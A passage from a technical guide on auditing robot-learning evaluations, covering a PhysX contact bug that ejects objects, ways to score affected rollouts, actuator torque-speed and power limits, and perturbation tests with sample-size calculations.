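$$\|ab\times ac\|^2\le 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in meters. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule discarded every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm². Small pieces of a thin basket wall produce perfectly good triangles of that size.

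After discarding one, the search could stop too early and return points that weren't the closest. PhysX then sometimes chose a face on the far side of the wall piece and measured the distance in the wrong direction. It added the thickness of the piece to the gap and reported the total as overlap, so a 15 mm gap next to a 6 mm wall would become a 21 mm overlap.

Removing 27.5 mm in one 4 ms step requires a speed of 6.9 m/s. The can left at about three times that speed, perhaps because several contact points pushed on it at once.

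Zhou and colleagues confirmed the cause outside the simulator by running PhysX's collision code on the recorded positions. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the much smaller threshold from PhysX 5.4.0, $2^{-46}$, it produced none of them, while four genuine overlaps kept their depth. In the simulator, changing only the threshold reduced the scripted can demonstrations with an artifact from 18 of 60 to 1 of 60.

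Like PhysX, MuJoCo can report a false penetration depth. In a LIBERO rollout, it reported that a mug was 243 mm inside a microwave part and applied a contact force of 412 N. MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 mm for the same pair.

These cases suggest a check that takes little compute. In one step, an overlap can't grow by more than the distance the two bodies move toward each other, so a depth that jumps from zero to 20 mm while they move 1 mm must be false. On RoboLab, 60 of the 832 events the team examined exceeded this limit by more than 2 mm.

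### The same overlap in three engines

False contacts do the most damage when the engine removes the overlap violently. To isolate this step, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket without a robot, in 300 positions, most of which overlapped it. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm. Speeds and distances are medians.

| Engine and settings | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
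|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.9 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 2.0 m/s | 3.8 cm |

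A second test pushed the can straight down into the basket floor and included Bullet. The table shows how fast the can came out.

| Engine and settings | From 10 mm deep | From 20 mm deep |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, stronger error correction | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

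PhysX produced the least violent ejections at a depth of 10 mm, but at 20 mm its ejections were four times as violent as those of the other engines at their default settings. With one setting changed, Bullet's ejections were more violent than PhysX's at both depths. An engineer who moves a policy to Bullet to check for ejections should report this setting, because it can determine the result.

NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has long warned PhysX users that objects that overlap when created may "explode", and it recommends limiting the depenetration speed. It also suggests more velocity iterations, one of the solver's two iteration counts. Zhou and colleagues got faster ejections when they raised both counts, so adding velocity iterations may work only when the other count stays the same.

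The guide adds that the same explosions can occur when the time step of a running simulation suddenly becomes much shorter. This affects the refinement test, which switches to finer steps shortly before a suspicious event. If two bodies overlap by 2 mm at that moment, separating them in one 5 ms step takes a speed of 0.4 m/s, but separating them in one 1.25 ms step takes 1.6 m/s. The engineer should switch when nothing overlaps deeply, or limit the depenetration speed in both runs.

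Repairing the collision code doesn't prevent every ejection. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX and pressed 32 mm into it. The light cube shot out at 63 m/s, almost five times the maximum speed a fall in the scene could have produced. The overlap was real, so the smaller threshold made no difference. MuJoCo simulated the same scene without an ejection.

### Four ways to score the rollouts

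LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 rollouts on the five tasks with thin-walled containers. Artifacts appeared in 40 of the 44 failures and 19 of the successes, so the score depends on how the engineer treats these 59 flagged rollouts. On RoboTwin's other 45 tasks, only 12 of the policy's 146 failures contained an artifact.

| Score | Treatment of the flagged rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the original outcomes | 216/260 = 83.1% |
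| Replay | Use the outcomes with gentler depenetration | 227/260 = 87.3% |
| Exclusion | Leave them out | 197/201 = 98.0% |
| Closed loop | Run the policy again with the limit always on | 87.1% |

For the replay score, the limit applied only to the ejected object and lasted 0.3 seconds. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, so the number of successes rose by 11.

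Each score depends on an assumption. The reported score counts every ejection against the policy. The replay score assumes that the policy would have acted the same way if the can had stayed in place. Exclusion assumes that the flagged rollouts were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if difficult placements also bring the can closer to the wall. Running the policy again assumes that the limit doesn't affect normal contacts, but on one task the success rate fell from 90 to 50 percent with the limit on.

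If only the flagged rollouts can change, the true rate lies between 75.8 percent, if all of them fail, and 98.5 percent, if all of them succeed. This wide range shows the uncertainty better than any of the four numbers alone.

The choice can also change which policy looks better. HyVLA, a second policy, scored 90.0 percent as reported, ahead of LingBot-VA. With the flagged rollouts excluded, HyVLA scored 95.6 percent but was behind LingBot-VA.

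Fixing the engine is better when possible. With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts, compared with 89 in the original engine, and artifacts fell from 12 to none. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721 in the original engine.

The gain from 89 to 98 is limited evidence by itself. Of the 83 starting scenes that both engines used, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the original. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. HyVLA's improvement from 269 to 290 successes out of 300 is stronger evidence.

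Zhou and colleagues also compared five policies on a real robot. HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the robot's almost perfectly. But the top four policies on the robot each succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 trials, so their order could easily change with more trials.

Faulty contacts also affected the score by influencing which scenes RoboTwin used. The benchmark tests a policy on a starting scene only if its own scripted demonstration succeeds there first. On the can task, it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the script's run contained an artifact. With the depenetration limit, 13 of those 16 runs passed.

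### Objects that start inside a table or stick to a gripper

Some violent contacts don't affect the score. LIBERO stores 2,000 starting scenes, and in 650 of them an object begins inside the floor or the table, up to 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.8 m/s. They come to rest before the policy acts, and the policy did about equally well in rollouts from these scenes (96.2 percent) and from the others (94.8 percent). An audit should ignore the settling period or, preferably, correct the starting positions, because a policy that could act immediately might learn to catch the objects in the air.

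In RoboLab, objects sometimes stay attached to a gripper after it opens, a less violent error that a detector looking for sudden motion can miss. Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule that flags a rollout if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object is touching only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 rollouts. In 10 of the 20 that the team checked, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it, and in the other 10 it moved normally.

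A force balance can help separate these cases. Suppose a 0.2 kg box hangs against the vertical side of one open finger. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the finger would have to press on the box with 3.9 N to hold it up. Nothing presses from the other side, so that force should accelerate the box away from the finger at about 20 m/s². If the box stays, the simulation is wrong. A mug can hang by its handle because the finger supports it from below.

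Only 5 of the 179 flagged rollouts succeeded, so the sticking rarely helped. The team didn't find its cause.

### From evaluation errors to learned exploits

Zhou and colleagues' study shows that a widely used simulator contained an error large enough to be worth exploiting. In the stress test, the typical can flew 1.55 m, so a reward for moving the can as far as possible would have strongly favored pressing it against the wall. The study doesn't show how often training turns such errors into exploits, because Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies and never trained one against the faulty engine.

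The replay method could test for this. Suppose a throwing policy succeeds in 67 of 100 rollouts, and 57 of those successes contain an ejection. If 50 of the 57 fail when replayed with gentler depenetration, and almost no failures become successes, most of the score depends on the ejections. For LingBot-VA, removing the ejections helped more often than it hurt. After the replays, the engineer should run the suspected policy closed-loop in a repaired engine to check whether it can also throw the can properly.

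SimuGuard would need changes to detect a walking robot that launches itself off the floor, because it tracks the objects named in the task. An energy audit is better suited to that case, because a robot can legitimately change its own speed very quickly.

A trained policy could also stay below the thresholds without anyone intending it. A contact that adds 0.30 m/s in each 4 ms step never reaches the per-step limit of 0.35 m/s, but after five steps the object has gained 1.5 m/s. The impulse over a 20 ms window, divided by the object's mass, would show the full gain. If the detector's flags become part of the training reward, training will favor such small, repeated pushes, so the engineer should keep at least one force check out of training.

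## Torque, speed and power limits

Even with realistic floor contact, a simulated robot can jump higher than its real motors allow. An energy ledger won't reveal this, because the simulated motors did supply the energy for the jump. To catch it, engineers have to compare the torque, speed and power at each simulated joint with what the real motor, gearbox and battery can deliver.

### How an action becomes a torque

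Policies for legged robots often choose a target angle for each joint and leave the torque to a position controller, which acts like a spring and a damper:

$$\tau_{\text{cmd}} = k_p\,(q^{*}-q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. With $k_p$ = 100 N·m/rad and $k_d$ = 2 N·m·s/rad, a joint that is 1.3 rad short of its target and moving toward it at 15 rad/s gets a command of 130 − 30 = 100 N·m. A simple actuator model clips this to a fixed limit, say 88 N·m, and applies the result immediately.

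The survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) criticizes simulators for treating actuators as perfect torque sources. That assumption is nearly accurate for the electrical part of a good drive. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) measured a hip motor whose torque followed its command almost perfectly up to 25 Hz. The larger errors come from effects that simple models leave out.

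| Left out | What a simulated policy can gain |
|---|---|
| Torque falls as the motor speeds up | Strong pushes at high speed |
| All joints share one battery | Full power at every joint at once |
| Commands arrive late | Instant corrections |
| Gearboxes have friction | Fast motion at little cost |
| Motors heat up | Heavy loads held indefinitely |
| Joints have hard stops that can break | A free brake for a swinging leg |

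Some of these effects are large. For ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot, Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a delay of 7.5 ms and joint damping of about 5 N·m·s/rad. At 4 rad/s, that damping absorbs 20 N·m of the joint's maximum 89 N·m. Near a joint stop, their controller gradually moves the target back to the stop, in simulation and on the robot, so it never pushes the joint into the stop. A leg can still swing into the stop under its own momentum, which their training penalizes.

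### A jump that passes the torque check

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, which leaves less voltage to drive current. At a fixed supply voltage, the highest available torque falls along a straight line:

$$\tau_{\max}(\omega)=\tau_0\left(1-\frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The stall torque $\tau_0$ is the motor's torque at standstill, and the no-load speed $\omega_0$ is the speed at which its torque falls to zero. The table compares the motor's torque-speed line with a fixed torque clip, using a hypothetical motor with a stall torque of 88 N·m and a no-load speed of 20 rad/s.

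| Speed (rad/s) | Torque, straight line (N·m) | Power, straight line (W) | Torque, fixed clip (N·m) | Power, fixed clip (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| 5 | 66 | 330 | 88 | 440 |
| 10 | 44 | 440 | 88 | 880 |
| 15 | 22 | 330 | 88 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 1,760 |

The motor can deliver at most 440 W, but the fixed clip allows up to 1,760 W. This factor of four applies to every motor with a straight torque-speed line. In *Push the Limit* (2026), which trained a full-size humanoid to sprint, the leg motors have a peak torque of 330 N·m and a no-load speed of 19.15 rad/s. If torque falls linearly between those two points, each motor can deliver about 1,580 W, while separate limits on torque and speed would allow 6,320 W.

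In a 12 kg hopping robot, the invented motor extends the leg by 0.2 m as the joint turns through 1 radian, with a constant lever arm of 0.2 m. With the fixed clip, the motor applies 88 N·m throughout, so the leg pushes on the floor with 440 N. The joint reaches 16.4 rad/s, and the robot leaves the floor at 3.3 m/s and rises 55 cm.

The rollout passes a torque check at 88 N·m and a speed check at 20 rad/s, but just before takeoff the motor delivers 1,440 W, more than three times its real maximum. When the simulation makes the torque limit fall in a straight line as speed rises, the same robot at full effort leaves the floor at 2.2 m/s and rises only 24 cm.

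### Peak and sustained limits

A motor may deliver a high torque for a moment but not for a minute, so each quantity needs two limits. For torque, speed or a rate of change $x$, a rollout complies if

$$\max_t |x_t| \le L_{\text{peak}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{h}{W}\sum_{t\in W}x_t^2}\;\le\; L_{\text{sustained}}$$

for every time window of length $W$, with $h$ the physics time step. Squaring suits torque in particular, because torque is proportional to current and the heat in the winding grows with the square of the current. For power, an ordinary average is enough. Position needs two ranges instead.

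| Quantity | Peak limit | Sustained limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The hard stops | A narrower range that the joint leaves only briefly |
| Speed | The highest safe speed of the motor and gearbox | Their rated speed for continuous running |
| Torque | The torque-speed curve | The torque the motor can hold without overheating |
| Power | The most that the drives and battery can supply at once | The average that the battery can supply |
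| Rate of change of torque | The fastest ramp the drive allows | A lower average rate that limits wear on the gears |

A motor's peak current is typically 5 to 10 times the current it can carry indefinitely, according to Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*. Suppose the invented motor can hold 20 N·m indefinitely, and a policy holds the robot in a crouch that needs 30 N·m. The winding then produces 2.25 times the heat it can shed at its highest safe temperature. If the motor warms with a time constant of 60 seconds, it reaches that temperature after about 35 seconds.

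*Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) used 20-second training episodes, which were too short for the motors to overheat. Its policies sometimes settled into unrealistic postures that kept excessive torque on some joints. The team added a penalty based on a safety margin for each motor, with thresholds tuned by hand.

Power must be checked across the whole robot. When Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the battery limited the current to 32 A, or about 1.5 kW at 48 V. The torque and speed limits of the 12 joints would together allow about 9 kW, so a rollout could satisfy every joint limit and still require several times the power the battery can supply.

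The total also has to include heat. On Tytan, another robot in that study, a hip motor that holds 50 N·m without moving does no mechanical work, but it still draws about 15 A through a resistance of 1.04 ohms, which takes 238 W from the battery.

### Auditing a rollout

The engineer logs each joint's angle, speed and delivered torque at every physics step. Checking commanded torque instead can raise a false alarm when the simulation enforces its limit correctly. In the controller example, the command was 100 N·m, but the joint received 88 N·m.

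The engineer then compares each pair of torque and speed values with the manufacturer's torque-speed curve. This curve often describes the motor without its gearbox. A 10:1 gearbox multiplies torque by 10, before losses, and divides speed by 10.

Counting violations is not enough, because a short violation can decide the outcome. The hopping robot pushes off for 0.12 seconds, which is 1.2 percent of a 10-second rollout. The work done outside the curve is more informative:

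$$W_{\text{excess}}=\sum_t h\,\max\big(0,\;\tau_t-\tau_{\max}(\omega_t)\big)\,\omega_t$$

for steps in which the motor drives the joint forward. In the jump, this comes to 48 of the 88 J that the motor delivered. The engineer should report it along with the number of violations and the share of time each joint spends at its limit. A joint that exceeds its no-load speed isn't always a violation by the motor, since an impact can spin it faster.

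Next, the engineer reruns the policy closed-loop with a stricter actuator model. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on a one-legged robot that learned front flips. A policy trained with fixed limits on torque and speed completed the flip in simulation under those limits. With the torque-speed curve added, the robot landed before completing the rotation. The policy had commanded torques beyond the curve at takeoff and just afterwards, when the knee folded quickly to speed up the spin.

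A second policy, trained with the curve, completed the flip both in simulation and on the real robot. The flip was therefore possible, but the first policy relied on torque that the motors couldn't produce. This fits the definition of an exploit well, although Kang and colleagues never ran the first policy on the robot.

The rerun can cause a false alarm if it changes more than the limits. In Isaac Lab, the physics engine runs the position controller for an "implicit" actuator, while separate code computes the torque for an "explicit" one. Isaac Lab's documentation warns that a policy trained with implicit actuators may not work with explicit ones on the same robot. According to mjlab's documentation, explicit actuators can also be less stable numerically, especially with high damping. The engineer should therefore first switch to an explicit actuator with the original fixed limits, then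 add the torque-speed curve only if the policy still works.

A log of motor torque also misses external loads. In an early hardware test by Kang and colleagues, the landing of the second flip fractured a gear in the robot's ankle. They then trained a policy with a penalty on the load that contact forces transmit back through the gears. The estimated peak load fell from about 21 to 17 N·m, and the robot completed eight trials without a mechanical failure. To check for excessive loads, the engineer can convert the logged contact forces into joint torques and compare them with the gearbox's rating.

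### Actuator models in Isaac Lab and MuJoCo

Isaac Lab and MuJoCo both offer a motor model with a torque-speed line, but the user has to select it. The table is based on Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* and Google DeepMind's description of MuJoCo's `dcmotor`.

| Effect | Isaac Lab | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed torque limit | Implicit and ideal position-controlled actuators | Motor and position actuators with a force range |
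| Torque that falls with speed | `DCMotor` | `dcmotor` |
| Limited rise of current | Not in `DCMotor` | Optional |
| Heating of the winding | Not in `DCMotor` | Optional |
| Friction | Static, dynamic and viscous | Constant and viscous, with an optional model of sticking and slipping |

Isaac Lab also has an actuator model with a command delay, one whose torque limit depends on the joint angle, and two that use neural networks. The motor models in both toolkits treat each joint separately, so the engineer has to use the log to check the total load on the battery.

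Similar parameter names can cause mistakes when an engineer copies settings between Isaac Lab and MuJoCo. Isaac Lab uses `saturation_effort` for the stall torque and `effort_limit` for the drive's torque cap, while MuJoCo uses `saturation:torque` for the cap. If a motor has a stall torque of 88 N·m and a cap of 40 N·m, copying `saturation_effort` into `saturation:torque` lets the simulated joint deliver 88 N·m at standstill instead of 40.

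If the simulator caps torque at the motor's continuous rating, a jump the real motor could manage may look impossible, but a cap at peak torque lets a policy hold that torque indefinitely. MuJoCo's heating option only partly fixes this. It raises the winding's resistance as the motor heats up, but it doesn't lower the current limit as a real drive would, so the engineer should also log the simulated temperature and compare it with the motor's rating.

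Isaac Lab's implicit actuators report only approximate torques, because PhysX doesn't expose the exact values. They also ignore the `velocity_limit` setting, so a user who relies on it may have no speed limit. The `velocity_limit_sim` setting does work, but the engine enforces it by braking any joint that moves too fast. A policy could use this as extra braking on landing, so the engineer should look for joints that stay at exactly that speed.

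### Learning the actuator from data

An actuator can have too many stages to describe easily with equations. In the ANYmal robot, a controller turns the position command into a desired torque, a motor drives a gearbox, and the gearbox deflects a spring that produces the torque at the joint. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, trained a neural network to predict that torque from the joint's recent position errors and speeds. They then trained policies using the network as the actuator model, and those policies worked on the real robot.

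Their approach needs torque measurements (about four minutes' worth, according to Bjelonic and colleagues) and works best for motions similar to those in the data. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) compared three kinds of neural network with a model based on the physics of hydraulics. In five walking experiments on the real robot, the physics-based model predicted the measured torque most accurately, and the paper notes that networks perform poorly outside their training data.

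Policy training can push a robot toward speeds and loads outside the data used to train the actuator network. If the network predicts too much torque there, nothing in the simulation prevents the policy from exploiting the error. The engineer can limit the network's output with the manufacturer's torque-speed curve and flag rollouts that leave the range of the recorded data.

### How much better models helped on real robots

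Bjelonic and colleagues trained three ANYmal policies, each in a different simulation, with the same rewards and without randomizing physical parameters. One simulation had no actuator model beyond the robot file, one used a newer version of the learned network, and one used friction, damping, inertia and delay fitted to about 20 seconds of leg motion in the air. On the real robot, the first policy failed at walking forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s.

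The first policy could still turn on the spot at 2 rad/s, so a turning test alone would not have revealed the problem. Its failure shows how much the actuator model matters, but it does not show that the policy had learned an exploit. The policy may have learned to control a robot with much less friction and delay than the real one.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) reports that, on a legged robot that could already walk, policies trained with a refined actuator model traveled 46 percent farther and deviated 75 percent less in rotation than policies trained with the baseline model.

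More extreme motions depend on different limits. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, then refined it with more training, adding one feature at a time. They graded how well the real robot performed each kind of motion.

| Motion | Before refinement | With motor limits | Plus wider randomization | Plus a penalty on braking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
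| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdance | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Failed, mostly through power protection | Stable |

The motor limits, which included a torque-speed curve and gearbox friction, were enough for flips. But the first step added refinement training along with these limits, and the training may account for part of the improvement. The results are grades without trial counts, except for the final policy, which succeeded in 143 of 157 trials.

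The acrobatics failures involved braking. A motor that slows a joint turns mechanical energy back into electrical energy, and too much at once can trigger the robot's protection circuits. Wang and colleagues penalized braking power above 150 W at the knees. An audit of only the power motors put into joints would have missed this limit.

Actuator models also differ in how they limit braking torque. At 15 rad/s, Isaac Lab's `DCMotor` lets the hypothetical motor brake with its full torque cap, although it can drive the joint with only 22 N·m. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the braking limit falls with speed too. A policy can therefore fail under one "stricter" model and pass under another, and choosing between them requires measuring the real drive.

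Another approach is to make the real motor behave more like the simulated one. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) makes real actuators follow a reference model and tests this on a seven-joint arm, a wheeled-legged robot and a humanoid. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how fast torque feedback on the company's robots compensates for errors in the actuator model. Feedback can correct for friction, but it can't make a motor exceed its maximum torque, so these robots need the same audit of limits.

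### Wrong limits in the robot file

An audit that takes its limits from the robot description file will pass any policy that exploits an error in that file. The engineer should use the manufacturer's data for the exact motor or, better, a measurement. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors and set the simulation's limits at the point on each curve where torque starts to fall steeply. For the robot's knee joint, these limits are 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s. Fixed limits at that point exclude impossible combinations of high torque and high speed, but also some fast, low-torque motions that the real motor could manage.

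Robots with the same name can have different motors. Wang and colleagues found that their G1's hip motor differed from the one in an earlier project's settings. The table shows the limits they used for the two motors when driving a joint, before accounting for friction.

| Motor | Torque at low speed | Torque at 20 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 7520-14.3, earlier project | 71 N·m | 71 N·m |
| 7520-22.5, their robot | 111 N·m | 37 N·m |

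Neither motor's limits are a conservative substitute for the other's. With the wrong file, the simulation would rule out a slow, strong push that the robot could make and allow a fast one that it couldn't.

Some joints also can't be described by a single torque limit. Tytan's knee has a lever mechanism whose gear ratio changes with the joint angle, so its maximum torque varies from 28 to 315 N·m. A file that lists 315 N·m lets the simulated knee produce up to 11 times the torque of the real one.

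Ankles often have two motors that work together. Suppose each can deliver 30 N·m, and the sum of their torques tilts the foot forward while the difference tilts it sideways. The ankle can then produce up to 60 N·m in either direction, and the file may list 60 N·m for both. Producing 60 N·m in both directions at once would require 60 N·m from one motor, twice its limit. *Control of Humanoid Robots with Parallel Mechanisms using Differential Actuation Models* (2025) avoids this by including the linkage in training and keeping the motor torques within their limits.

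Some joints may not use the intended actuator model. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)*, a joint without an explicit actuator keeps the stiffness and damping in the robot file. If the engineer overlooks one knee, that knee may keep an idealized motor while the other has a realistic one. Printing each joint's actuator model and limits makes the mismatch easy to spot.

### When a motor at its limit is no cause for concern

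A policy can saturate a motor, or run it at its limit, without exploiting the simulator. The highest jump usually requires full effort. The successful flip policy by Kang and colleagues drove the knee motor close to the edge of its torque-speed curve, and the real robot reproduced the motion. Unusual speed doesn't prove an exploit either. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports policies that ran at over 5.2 m/s on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

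Saturation is a problem when the simulated limit is higher than the real one, or when the policy has no torque left to correct an error. A weak battery makes the second problem worse. If the supply voltage drops by 10 percent, the invented motor's stall torque falls to 79 N·m and its no-load speed to 18 rad/s. At 15 rad/s, the available torque then falls from 22 to 13 N·m, a loss of 40 percent.

If a policy spends much of its time at the torque-speed limit, the engineer should repeat the rollout with the torque-speed curve for the lowest battery voltage expected in the trial. If the policy fails only in that run, it hasn't exploited the simulator, but the robot should start its trial with a full battery.

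## Changing masses, friction and delays to expose fragile behavior

In a perturbation test, an engineer changes a physical parameter of the simulation, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or a delay, and runs the trained policy closed-loop to see whether it still succeeds. Rerunning a policy with a weak battery is one example. The policy stays fixed during the test, unlike in domain randomization, which makes such changes during training.

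If $\xi_0$ stands for the parameter values used in training and $S(\xi)$ for the policy's success rate at the values $\xi$, the test measures the drop

$$D(\delta)=S(\xi_0)-S(\xi_0+\delta)$$

for a change $\delta$. A large drop after a small change suggests that the policy depends on the training values.

### Choosing the changes

The size of the changes should be based on measurements of the real robot. Suppose the simulated robot weighs 12 kg and the real one 12.4 kg with its cables. Tilt tests around the laboratory give friction coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9, and commands take 8 to 14 ms to reach the motors. A policy that fails inside those ranges may well fail on the robot, whether or not it relies on an exploit, but a failure at a friction coefficient of 0.1 matters little for a trial in that laboratory.

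The engineer starts by varying one parameter at a time. With seven values for each of three parameters, including the training value, this takes 19 settings. *SafeMind* (2026) reports such a test of a controller for four-legged robots. The rate of safety violations was about 0.7 percent with masses 15 percent higher or lower, 1.3 percent with 40 percent less friction, and 3.0 percent when the controller ran at 50 Hz.

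Changes that do little harm separately can do more harm when combined. *NavRL++* (2026) tested a navigation policy trained in a clean simulation. The worst single disturbance, a perception failure, lowered success by more than 5 percent. All the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10 percent, and by more than 15 percent in crowded scenes. Testing every combination of seven values for each of three parameters would require 343 settings, so it is more practical to test the eight combinations of extreme values and some random ones.

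### Reading a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve plots a policy's success rate against one parameter. The table gives invented curves for three policies trained with a friction coefficient of 0.80. Policy C climbs a 37-degree ramp, and the other two work on level ground.

| Friction coefficient | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 81% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 88% | 8% | 0% |
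| 0.78 | 92% | 31% | 74% |
| 0.80 (training) | 93% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.82 | 93% | 35% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 6% | 95% |

Policy A's success rate falls gradually. Policy B is the most suspicious because it works only near the training value and its success rate drops sharply on both sides. Policy C's success rate also drops sharply, but basic mechanics explains why, since feet that rely on friction slide down a 37-degree ramp when the coefficient of friction is below 0.75.

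A steep curve can also mean that the policy cannot adapt. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a policy without adaptation got worse quickly as the robot's trunk mass and joint limits moved away from their normal values. The study used an "oracle" policy as an upper bound. This kind of comparison helps explain a steep drop, because if a policy that knows the changed values still succeeds, the task is still possible and the weakness is in the policy being tested.

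### How many rollouts a drop requires

With ten rollouts per setting, a policy might succeed ten times at the training value and eight times after a change. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists 95 percent Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72 to 100 percent, and eight with 49 to 94 percent, so these results can't show whether the change mattered.

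For larger samples, an approximate 95 percent interval for the drop between two settings is

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the observed success rates in $n_1$ and $n_2$ rollouts. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, report suitable numbers for a humanoid walking policy trained with domain randomization. It succeeded in 1,928 of 2,048 rollouts within its training ranges (94.1 percent) and in 1,832 of 2,048 when the team widened the ranges by 10 percent (89.5 percent). The drop is 4.7 points, plus or minus 1.7, so the interval runs from 3.0 to 6.4 points. With the same rates and only 100 rollouts per setting, it would run from about −3 to 12 points and include no drop at all.

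The next table shows roughly how many rollouts each setting needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Success rate after the change | Rollouts per setting |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11 |
| 70% | 59 |
| 80% | 197 |
| 85% | 683 |

Detecting a drop in success rate takes more rollouts when the rate is near 50 percent. *Physical AI* gives about 356 rollouts per policy for distinguishing 70 percent from 60 percent. A sharp drop is therefore easy to find, while a small one takes hundreds of rollouts, which is usually practical in simulation but rarely on a robot.

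The engineer can often run fewer rollouts by using the same starting states in both settings and counting the states where the outcomes differ. The number needed then depends on how often the outcomes differ. Abuelsamen gives 57 matched pairs for a 20-point difference, and *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives 600 to 1,500 for a 5-point difference.

Testing many settings makes a false alarm more likely. If the engineer makes 18 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a policy with perfectly flat curves has a 60 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. Any setting that raises an alarm needs retesting with fresh rollouts.

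### Do exploits need exact values?

Changing masses, friction and delays to find exploits relies on two premises, each of which is sometimes false. The first is that an exploit works only at the simulator's exact values, so a small change makes it fail. The second is that a sound policy tolerates the same change.

Some exploits need exact values, such as a trick that depends on one precise sequence of impacts, but others work across a wide range. In the stress test by Zhou and colleagues, PhysX ejected a can almost as often when it was ten times heavier. A policy that used those ejections could easily pass a test that varied the can's mass by 20 percent.

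Simulated motors that outperform the real ones can leave a similar margin. If the 12 kg hopping robot from the discussion of actuators is made 10 percent heavier, a fixed torque limit still lets it rise 48 cm in simulation. A policy that has to clear a 40 cm box would pass, although the real motor can't lift even the original robot that high.

*A Balanced Data Diet* describes an earlier project that gave its simulated gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100. At that value, two pads pressing with 0.05 N each can hold up a 1 kg box. Halving the coefficient would only raise the required force to 0.1 N per pad, so to expose this grip the engineer has to lower friction to a measured value, however large the change.

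The project also used a "max" rule, which applies the larger of two surfaces' friction coefficients to the contact between them. Varying the box's own coefficient from 0.3 to 1.0 would not change its friction against the pads, whose coefficient is 100. Before trusting a flat curve, the engineer should check that each setting changes the friction actually applied at the contact, for example by running the block-on-a-slope test at each one.

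Retraining at realistic friction may not show whether a real gripper can do the task. *Balanced Data Diet* trained rod-insertion policies from scratch with pad friction coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and only training at 2 was stable. The failures at lower friction show that learning was difficult, but they don't prove that the task is impossible for a real gripper.

### Errors that every variant keeps

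Cha and colleagues explain mathematically why changing parameters can leave an engine's errors in place. They show that a changed parameter has the same effect as an extra torque in the original simulation. In the notation used earlier for the equations of motion,

$$M\dot v+c=\tau+J^{T}f+\tau_{\xi}(s)$$

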